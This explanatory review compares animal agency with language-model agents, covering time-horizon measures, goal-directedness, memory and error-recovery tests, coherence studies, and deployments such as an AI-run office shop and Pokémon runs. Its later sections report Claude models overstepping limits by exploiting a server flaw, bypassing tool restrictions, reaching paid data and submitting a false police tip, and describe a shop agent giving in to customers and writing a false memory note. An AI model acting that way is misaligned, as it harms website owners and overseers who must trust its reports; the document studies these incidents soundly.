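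Nguyen and Fithian also object that an extra hour or a tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same improvement. They used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task is for AI, and compared that difficulty with the time the task takes people. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

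In the years just after GPT-4, the best models had horizons in that range. Their horizons grew several times longer, but much of that growth reflected only a small gain in ability. Action may therefore have lagged behind knowledge for somewhat longer than METR's chart suggests. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in the chart, and their estimates of ability follow METR's figures very closely when both are on the same scale. But they warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty may change again for tasks longer than a day.

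Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to split among workers, while people nearly always divide a year-long project into smaller pieces. An agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to complete a project of any length, with some copies planning the work and others doing the parts. She doubts this would fully work, because people on a large project benefit from a shared sense of its purpose that no list of tasks captures. If she is wrong, a horizon of a few weeks could in practice be nearly unlimited.

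The most serious limitation is that METR's tasks are unusually tidy. METR rates each one on sixteen features that make real work messy, and the average score is only 3.2 out of 16. The tasks have clear instructions, and a program can score them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels.

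Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published for their internal research work. He calculates that, at 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he reconstructs an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks.

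Naam estimated the longer figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, rather than taking them directly from METR's tests, so they include an additional source of error. He also discusses the objection that the ratio would exaggerate the difference if some of the companies' tasks were impossible. But a factor of 33 is far larger than the 2.3 that errors in human times could produce, and some of it probably reflects the difference between tidy tasks and everyday work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports similar evidence. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where she works, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

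### Tasks that need judgment

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can quickly check the result, but nobody can tell within minutes whether a new research direction was a good choice. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the three measures that showed faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. If training with checkable rewards produced much of the recent growth in horizons, growth should be weaker on tasks whose results a program can't quickly check.

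METR's November update tested this with work that depends on judgment. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored the tests and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Neither knowledge nor task length fully explains the philosophy result. Scoring an argument involves no long chain of actions, and the models have read more philosophy than any philosopher. They seem to lack a reliable sense of quality where no answer key exists. Designing a useful test requires both this sense and the ability to see a project through. A model could therefore have a horizon of several weeks on checkable software tasks and still be poor at deciding which tasks are worth doing.

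### Why the two curves share no scale

If both curves were drawn on one chart, the distance between them would mean nothing. An exam score is a percentage of the questions its developers chose and cannot exceed 100, while a time horizon has no upper limit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. Going from 80% to 90% on an exam may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from 10% to 20%, and no formula converts either gain into hours.

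How long GPT-4's 4-minute horizon looks on a chart depends on the scale of the axis, and both linear and logarithmic scales are valid. On a linear axis that runs up to a 40-hour week, 4 minutes is less than 0.2% of the way up, and GPT-4 looks almost incapable compared with its 86.4% on MMLU. On a logarithmic axis from GPT-2's 2 seconds to the same 40 hours, where each doubling takes up equal space, 4 minutes is 43% of the way up.

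Comparing dates avoids this problem but requires choosing a threshold. Models reached a 50% horizon of about an hour roughly two years after GPT-4's near-expert result on MMLU, and a 50% horizon of a full working day roughly three years after it. They reached a day-long horizon at 80% success later still. The choice of exam also matters. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam started at 8% in early 2025, when agents already had an even chance of completing tasks of nearly an hour, so on that exam alone the two abilities appear to rise together, with no clear order between them.

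## Controlled tests of goal pursuit, memory and error recovery in language models

An AI agent can fail a long task because it cut corners, forgot something it had learned earlier, or made a small mistake and built on it. A time horizon doesn't distinguish between these causes. Researchers have therefore designed narrower tests of goal pursuit, memory and error recovery in language models, roughly comparable to the experiments on rats, jays and ants.

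### Goal pursuit: measuring blocks

A model that builds a poor tower of blocks may be bad at measuring blocks, or it may be able to measure them well but not do so. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to tell these cases apart. It defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A weak model can therefore be fully goal-directed if it does as well as its skills allow.

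The models worked with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall, using typed commands. Each measurement contained a random error of typically about 10% of the block's height, and the instructions explained that repeated measurements would give a better estimate. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. Everitt and colleagues also gave each model the measuring job on its own and recorded its errors. They used those errors to simulate how tall the towers would be if the model measured just as carefully during the larger task. The score is

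goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of random choices, and *R*\* is the result that its measured skills would allow. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average and the tallest pair makes one of 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but actually averages 16.2. Its score is 1.2 divided by 1.8, or about 0.67.

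Other tasks required splitting the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. When the model had to build the towers, the software replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

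Most of the models fell short of what their skills allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then built a poor arrangement. It had identified the right method, so lack of knowledge does not explain the failure. The greater length of the text did not explain it either. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well below what its skills allowed.

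The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. But the score measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Developers train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and this training could discourage a model from taking a tenth measurement. Everitt and colleagues compare such a model to an animal that balances its goal against the need to save energy.

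The results are also old by late 2026 standards. They include no reasoning models, because the ones the researchers tried often made up replies that should have come from the simulated environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes a more demanding test, which changes the agent's environment in controlled ways and examines the model's internal activity for signs that it represents the goal.

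### Memory: history, notes and changed weights

Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that language-model agents differ from normal agents, whose own state carries over, because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. An agent built on a model can still keep its experience in the context window, in written notes or in changes to the model's weights, and these need separate tests.

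Many tests of the context window measure only recall. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), widely used benchmarks such as LongMemEval and LoCoMo test whether a model can retrieve a fact from earlier in a long interaction. But a person can remember every move of a lost chess game without learning to play better. To test for improvement, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems sequences of related tasks in six domains and measured how much better each system did with its earlier experience than without it.

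Leaving the history in the context window worked better than using software designed to manage memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain history ranks first on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard. The same model running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, learned just as much from experience but scored slightly lower overall and cost about a quarter more. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often read too much into their latest observation or failed to reuse what they had learned on earlier tasks.

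Models need written notes when their history no longer fits in the context window. Epoch AI tested note-taking with Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure, so models probably learned little about it in training. The part used in the test has 21 objectives and takes an experienced player two to four hours. In the first version of the test, models played it 10 or 30 times, could keep notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count.

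Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found almost no learning in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In this game, "fatigue" uses up the player's cards, which ends the day sooner. Expert players accumulate about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and random players about 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both averaged 2.1. The models also tried few different decks of cards, although they could use most of their games to experiment. An experienced player's strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the models made limited use of good notes in addition to writing poor ones.

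Newer models surpassed this result within months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares models that played ten games with models that played only two and had to do their best immediately. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with the longer practice in one version of the test, and other leading models completed 2 to 3 more. GPT-6 Astra's average score was higher than the median human's. The human comparison is unusually fair because 13 people had completed the test under similar conditions, with up to ten games each and nearly the same information. The best of them completed all 21 objectives.

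The comparison between ten games and two shows that practice helped, but it does not show that notes were the reason, because the models could take notes in both. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the model, the task and the computing budget the same and varying only the experience that the agent retains. A company that audited the July version for Epoch AI found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. The company suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it regards keeping notes in order as part of the ability it wants to measure. This makes sense in a comparison with animals, which have to organise their own memories.

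Results on professional work are less encouraging. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), each task is a series of five assignments. Agents must pass one assignment to unlock the next, and later assignments build on earlier ones. Feedback and a chance to revise raised completion by a median of only 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and software. The best combination passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. *MemoryArena* (2026) also reports low success on tasks spread over several sessions, in which later steps depend on what the agent found out earlier.

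Lasting change to the model is the form of memory closest to how animals learn, but it is the least developed. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes a method that makes small changes to a model's weights while it works, and compares it with summaries, retrieval of stored text and no memory at all. The models are small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the changes build up within a single episode. Such an experiment can show that a model learned during one long task, but not that its learning would survive thousands of other experiences, as a rat's must.

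Notes have an advantage over changed weights because one model can pass them to another. But *Learning on the Job* cites evidence that a model using another's notes can do worse than it would with none, partly because the notes include shortcuts that suited only the model that wrote them.

### Error recovery: a hundred steps at 99%

Small error rates matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. It will complete 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it repairs half of its errors without taking extra steps, each step effectively succeeds 99.5% of the time, and its chance of finishing rises to about 61%. If it repairs nine errors in ten, its chance is about 90%.

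Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to *s*. If *p* is the accuracy of each step, the number of steps is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a 50% chance of success, *H* is 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. Raising accuracy by less than one percentage point can therefore make the longest manageable task ten times as long. This may be one reason time horizons kept growing quickly while scores on older exams levelled off.

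The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this with an exercise that needs almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "river" is 14 and "table" is −30, the correct total is 14 after "river" and −16 after "table".

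All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first fifteen turns right. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly only if it got less than about 95.5% of turns right. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the exercise went on, whereas people usually get better at a task with practice.

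The longer text or the models' own earlier mistakes could have caused this decline. Sinha and colleagues tested the two causes separately by changing the earlier answers in the text. When they made all of them correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the lower accuracy fell at that turn, an effect they call self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another. Larger models handled long texts better but still showed self-conditioning.

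Reasoning models did not have this weakness. Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. The training may have made them aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. But their written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, so they may have escaped the old mistakes by ignoring them rather than by noticing and correcting them. Deleting the earlier history also helped models that did not reason, but asking them to check their answers did not completely solve the problem.

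Reasoning also increased how many numbers a model could add in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four when it answered directly, while R1, a reasoning model from the same company, managed more than 100. Sinha and colleagues then measured the longest sum that leading models got right at least 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 numbers and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one uncorrected error in every 10,000 steps. That rate does not apply to ordinary work, because the model saw all the words at once and could add their numbers in any order, whereas an agent repairing a program has to wait for the result of each change before choosing the next.

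The running total is also a limited test of recovery because its main measure gives no credit for correcting an earlier mistake. In a more direct test using blocks, Everitt and colleagues asked models to build a 15-block tower, which fell down when it reached a certain height. The models could then stop or start again. Except for the Gemini models, those that scored higher for goal-directedness were also more likely to rebuild. However, the collapse was more obvious than many failures in real work. A desert ant responds to a less obvious sign of failure when it starts searching because its nest is not where it should be.

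### Whether smarter systems are more coherent

Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a very intelligent system would pursue its goals consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, tested this assumption with an informal survey. Four people listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five judges ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single, consistent set of goals explains what the entity does. The judges were scientists he knew, and he did not tell them his hypothesis.

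Within each category (living creatures, organisations and AI models), the more intelligent one group of judges ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. The judges also rated AI models as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain this difference, because greater intelligence lasts in a species only if it helps animals survive and reproduce. Language models did not go through that selection. This explanation fits well with the idea that agency came before knowledge in animals and after it in language models, but it is a guess about why 11 people ranked the entities as they did.

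The rankings are weak evidence. The judges largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood coherence differently. Commenters in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a discussion of the survey on the forum LessWrong, argued that people call something coherent when its behaviour is easy to describe. One pointed out that an oak tree in a box would not pull a lever for water when it was thirsty. A rat would, but the oak seems more coherent because it does so little. The choice of organisations may also have created a misleading pattern. If organisations become famous by being either clever or well coordinated, the two qualities will seem to conflict among famous ones even if they are unrelated in general.

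Another commenter objected that danger does not depend on coherence. People are less consistent than amoebas, but they kill amoebas by pouring bleach down drains. Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this objection by suggesting that a system's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If ability rises from 10 to 100 while that fraction falls from 0.9 to 0.5, effective ability still rises from 9 to 50.

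Three years later he and four colleagues replaced the judges with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the inconsistent part. The error of a bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too high is all bias. The error of a scale that reads 2 kg too high half the time and 2 kg too low the other half is all variance. Both scales have an average squared error of 4. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities.

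Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their errors was inconsistent across attempts. Because harder questions also take longer, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. Both were about equally accurate, but the errors in the long attempts were less consistent.

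On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as inconsistent or slightly more so. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

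Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers but leaves bias unchanged. If variance makes up 80% of the error, averaging four answers reduces its share to 50%. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent that has deleted a file cannot average that action with three others. Inconsistency can therefore build up over a long task unless the agent corrects itself.

Critics objected mainly to the word "incoherence". RobertM (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a nearly perfect model counts as highly incoherent if its few errors are inconsistent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent. Suppose an improved model cuts total error from 40 units to 10 while its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 50% to 80%. Inconsistent error falls from 20 units to 8 and consistent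 error from 20 to 2, so the model is more reliable in both respects even though it counts as more incoherent.

RobertM also argued that the test could miss a model that hides a bad goal until it has a chance to act on it. One of the researchers replied under the post that such a model would count as biased, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody intended. This answers the objection only if the test includes the situation in which the model would act on that goal. The researchers conceded that some of their writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, and they revised it to make clear that they had measured only the make-up of errors.

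The finding about long reasoning also has problems. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the pattern would come from the questions, not the models. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* objects that a single measure of inconsistency combines failures that have different causes and would need different remedies.

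The survey and the experiments give reason to doubt that intelligence automatically brings consistency, but they do not show that more capable models are worse at pursuing goals. A model could not finish tasks that take a person a working week if it kept losing track of what it was doing. Sinha's team also found that larger models stayed accurate for more turns.

### Which animal tests have a fair counterpart

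Some of the abilities that researchers have demonstrated in animals now have reasonable tests for language models, while others have only a loose equivalent or none:

| Ability | Closest test for language models | How fair the comparison is |
|---|---|---|
| Getting better with practice | Repeated games of Earthborne Rangers | Good, at least with humans |
| Trying again after a setback | The falling tower | Fairly good |
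| Getting back on course without a clear signal of failure | The running total | Poor: the main measure ignores corrections |
| Remembering what happened, where and when | Questions about a long chat history | Poor: the record is already in the prompt |
| Acting according to what an outcome is now worth | No established test | None |
| Starting to pursue a goal without instructions | No established test | None |

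Persistence is easy to compare between animals and models but hard to interpret. Psychologists sometimes measure motivation by requiring more work for each further reward and seeing when the subject gives up. Measuring a block repeatedly is similar, because each measurement improves the estimate less than the last. But Everitt and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command. A model that keeps measuring may therefore not be pursuing a goal, just as a rat may keep pressing a lever out of habit.

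The memory test for scrub jays does not translate well to language models because a jay has to store an event when it happens, without knowing that a test will follow, whereas in LongMemEval the model receives the whole conversation with the dates attached. A fairer test would let an agent work for several days, remove the history, and then check whether its notes recorded what happened and when.

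The spoiled-reward test is harder still to adapt. A rat that has become ill after eating a food wants it less, without being told to stop pressing the lever. If a researcher tells a model that an outcome is now worthless, the model can follow that as a new instruction. A closer equivalent would use reinforcement learning to train a model to obtain an outcome, lower the value of that outcome in separate training, and then check whether the model still tried to obtain it. Everitt and colleagues list the test among the standard measures of goal-directedness, but say that existing tests for animals and humans do not apply directly to language models.

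In every test of models described here, the experimenter also supplies the goal in the prompt. A rat is already hungry when an experiment starts, so the experimenter only has to provide a lever.

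## What deployed AI agents do over long periods

Two public experiments have let language models run for weeks or months at a time. In one, Claude models managed a small shop in an office. In the other, they tried to finish a Pokémon game on a livestream. Both experiments began in early 2025 and continued with newer models. In each, the model got its goal from its instructions and relied on written notes to remember what it had done.

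### An office shop in San Francisco

Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It looked for products on the web, set prices, asked Andon Labs staff to restock the shelves and talked to customers on Slack. Claudius kept notes, including balances and expected cash flow, because the shop's full history would not fit in the model's context window.

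Claudius lost money. Its steepest loss came when it bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. The cubes had become popular after an employee light-heartedly asked for one. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

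Claudius was still under instructions to make a profit, and it could sensibly discuss why the discounts were a problem, but it kept giving in to whoever had just written to it. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests.

Claudius also made a strange error about itself. On 31 March 2025, it referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. By the next morning it was promising to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never took place, in which it was told that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke to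 believe it was human. After giving employees this explanation, it went back to normal work.

Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how Claudius recovered. The false note may have helped by giving Claudius a reason to stop acting like a person. If so, the agent recovered without finding out what had gone wrong, much as a lost desert ant does, but it also left a false record in its memory.

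Anthropic's *Project Vend* follow-up (December 2025) covers a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic added customer records, reminders and an inventory list that always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. It also required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product, and counts this requirement among its most effective changes. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business opened branches in New York and London. Because the models, tools and instructions all changed, and employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts, the results do not show how much of the improvement came from better models.

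Giving Claudius a manager worked less well. Anthropic had another agent, Seymour Cash, set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Sometimes the two agents spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses. Cotra discusses the idea of completing very large projects by dividing the work among copies of one agent, and shared weaknesses are a problem for that idea.

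People still had to catch some of the worst mistakes. Both agents were ready to agree months ahead on a price for January onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The law was probably in the models' training data, since it is a well-known oddity, but neither agent checked whether the deal was legal. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the offer was below California's minimum wage. Many customers were trying to trick the agents, so an ordinary shop might have fewer of these problems.

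### A year of Pokémon Red

In Pokémon Red, a children's game from the 1990s, the player explores towns and caves, collects creatures and wins battles with them. David Hershey of Anthropic built the software that lets Claude play it. The software sends Claude a picture of the screen and some information about the game's state, and Claude replies with button presses. Claude also keeps notes, because a full game takes tens of thousands of steps.

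Early on, Claude could think of a clever plan and then misjudge the result. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* describes a run in which Claude escaped from a cave by deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint, which made the game return it to a nearby town. Claude wrongly concluded that it had got through the cave and deleted all its notes about it.

Claude Opus 4.5 got much further, mostly because it kept trying. It spent about 50,000 steps over several weeks in one office building because it kept ignoring a key card on the floor. It then spent another 112,000 steps in a mansion, where it repeatedly wrote down wrong conclusions about which switches moved which barriers. These two buildings account for about four-fifths of the roughly 200,000 steps it needed to reach the last major obstacle, a cave where the player must push boulders onto switches. Viewers often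 declared the run hopeless. The model kept pursuing its goal throughout, but the software helped by resending the instructions at every step.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached the same cave in about 30,000 steps, then stayed there for months because it had trouble recognising the switches. One viewer recalled that it had written a useful note about what a switch looked like, but later deleted it while tidying its files. Better models had not fully solved how to decide which memories to keep.

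Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. It could see the switches, and it abandoned failing tactics sooner. After losing to the final opponent, it bought healing items before trying again. Its readiness to change course also wasted time, because it sometimes left dungeons it could have completed. The comparison between models is rough, since each model's record comes mainly from one long run and Hershey kept changing the software. For Opus 4.7, he added tools for zooming in and saving screenshots, and he let the model enter more button presses in one step. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished the companion game, Pokémon Blue, a year earlier with more help from its software.

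Later models needed less of that help. According to Anthropic's launch page for Claude Fable 5, quoted by the blogger qingze, the model completed a Pokémon game using only the picture on the screen, without maps or navigation aids. But qingze reports in *The Brave Wanderer* that Fable 5 had memorised guides to the game and wrote down the name of one item 141 turns before the game showed it. A language model can use what it has read instead of exploring, which an animal in unfamiliar territory cannot do, so playing a famous game makes the model look better at learning from experience than it is.

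### Working around restrictions

The shop agent gave up its goal too easily, but models can also keep going when they should stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases involving real websites and servers. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and considered the real-world impact minimal.

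Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls "persistence". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the term means that Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Like error recovery, this requires the agent to notice that one approach has failed and find another. But the obstacle is a restriction, such as a website charging for data, rather than a malfunction. Controlled measures of error recovery, such as rebuilding a fallen tower, give credit for trying again, so they cannot show whether an agent knows when to stop.

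The best-known case fits this description less well. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 was following an instruction to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Police did not know about the incident until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it.

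The model seems to have faced no restriction here. It failed to account for a real police force receiving the form. This case also comes closest of all these cases to a model setting its own goal, but the model did so because its instructions told it to invent a task.

The delay shows how hard it can be to supervise agents after the fact. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of the cases were found in a review of transcripts that began in July. Anthropic first searched its cybersecurity tests and later searched other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The company says these tools blocked every case in the report.

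None of this shows how often the models misbehave. Rijo points out that Anthropic investigated its own products and did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Ten incidents in a thousand runs would be alarming, while ten in ten million would suggest that the models nearly always stop when they should. Anthropic was also looking for misbehavior, so its report doesn't count the runs in which Claude met a restriction and stopped.

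Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs from a more serious set of tests. That rate, about one in five, is a poor guide to the model's behavior in ordinary work, because the testers had asked it to break into a simulated network and some of its usual safeguards were off.

### Persistence and standing goals

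These cases show that language models are not passive by nature, although they don't establish how often models act this way. In 2023, GPT-4 failed most tasks on test websites. By 2026, Claude models were getting around restrictions on real websites. Language models still get their goals from a prompt, but they now put much more effort into achieving them.

This persistence might be just a habit of completing tasks, learned from reward. Suppose that during training a model gets no reward when it stops at a barrier, but gets full reward in one out of ten attempts to get around it. Reinforcement learning will then favour getting around barriers, unless the developer also penalises doing so or rewards stopping. A model trained this way could work persistently on any task it received and have no goal left once the task was over.

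Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of earlier cybersecurity incidents supports this explanation. The models always kept to the exercises they had been given, whereas a model with a goal of its own might have used its access for something unrelated. In some cases they tried to stop, and they did not hide what they had done or try to coordinate with other agents. But a simple misunderstanding does not fully explain their behavior. Researchers changed one transcript so that it contained stronger signs of a real setting. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that this made real harm more likely, but it went on attacking anyway.

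The shop fits the same explanation. Claudius sacrificed long-run profit to satisfy the latest customer, and the agents in the October report ignored restrictions to finish their current task. Both put the immediate request first. A model with strong standing goals should have been harder to talk into a discount. But the shop ran on older models, so the two kinds of behaviour may have different causes.

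Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, which could help to distinguish the two explanations. If persistence is a learned habit, rewarding models for stopping and asking should also reduce it on tasks outside the training. A model with a standing goal would be more likely to pursue the same aim in unrelated tasks, or to keep acting after a task had ended. Anthropic's cases include neither, but the company chose them and left out details to protect the organisations involved. The cases also do not show what persistence implies about drives to survive or gain power.

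## Whether intelligence has to be built on agency

In animals, acting came long before language and abstract knowledge. That order could be an accident of evolution or a requirement for intelligence. If agency has to come first, a system that starts with language should run into trouble, either because it never understands what it says or because nobody can get it to act well. Several researchers expected this, for different reasons, and some of their expectations have now been tested with language models.

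### Brooks and the robot insects

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made the best-known engineering argument from evolution around 1990. Most AI researchers at the time worked separately on parts of human intelligence, such as vision, language and logic, and planned to connect them later. Brooks thought they should start with perception and movement, because evolution took far longer to produce animals that could move, see and survive than it then took to produce language and expert knowledge. On the one-year calendar of animal history, language takes up only about the last two hours. Brooks inferred that perceiving and moving are the hard part, and that reasoning is fairly simple once a creature can do both. Moravec's paradox is the related observation that computers do well at things people find hard, such as chess, and badly at things a toddler finds easy.

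Brooks therefore advised engineers to follow the same path as evolution. According to the University at Buffalo course notes *Brooks* (2003), the plan was to begin with simple but complete systems, such as robotic insects, and make mobility, vision and survival the foundation for "true intelligence". One of his robots had three layers of control. The lowest kept it from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and the third sent it toward distant places. He got each layer working before adding the next. The robot had no central map or plan because it could keep checking its sensors instead. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study of Brooks's paper of the same name, quotes him calling this gradual process a "very approximate hand waving model of evolution".

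How long an ability took to evolve is weak evidence of how difficult it is. Language may have appeared late because it is hard, or because it is useful only to large-brained animals that live in groups. In either case, we could infer little from the delay about how hard it is to walk or see.

Engineers also built language models without going through the robot-insect stage, so Brooks was wrong about what they had to build first. He was closer to the truth about which part is hard, since robots are still much less capable than agents that work on a computer.

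### Models tested by action

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) argue for a different kind of dependence, one that concerns what understanding is rather than how hard it is to build. Brains and generative AI systems both make predictions, but an animal uses its predictions to control what happens to it, and finds out whether they were right whenever it acts. Pezzulo and colleagues consider this constant testing essential to "genuine understanding".

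Suppose a child notices that the needle of a barometer drops before storms. Watching alone won't show her whether the needle causes the storms, but if she pushes it down and the sky stays blue, she learns that it doesn't. A language model in pretraining is like a child who can only watch.

But much of what the model reads was written by people who did intervene in the world. A physics textbook largely records interventions and their results, so a model that has never touched a barometer can learn what happens when someone interferes with one. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) concede a general version of this point in *Shared worlds, shared minds*. They write that agency might be unnecessary with a large and varied enough dataset, because the data could cover every situation that matters.

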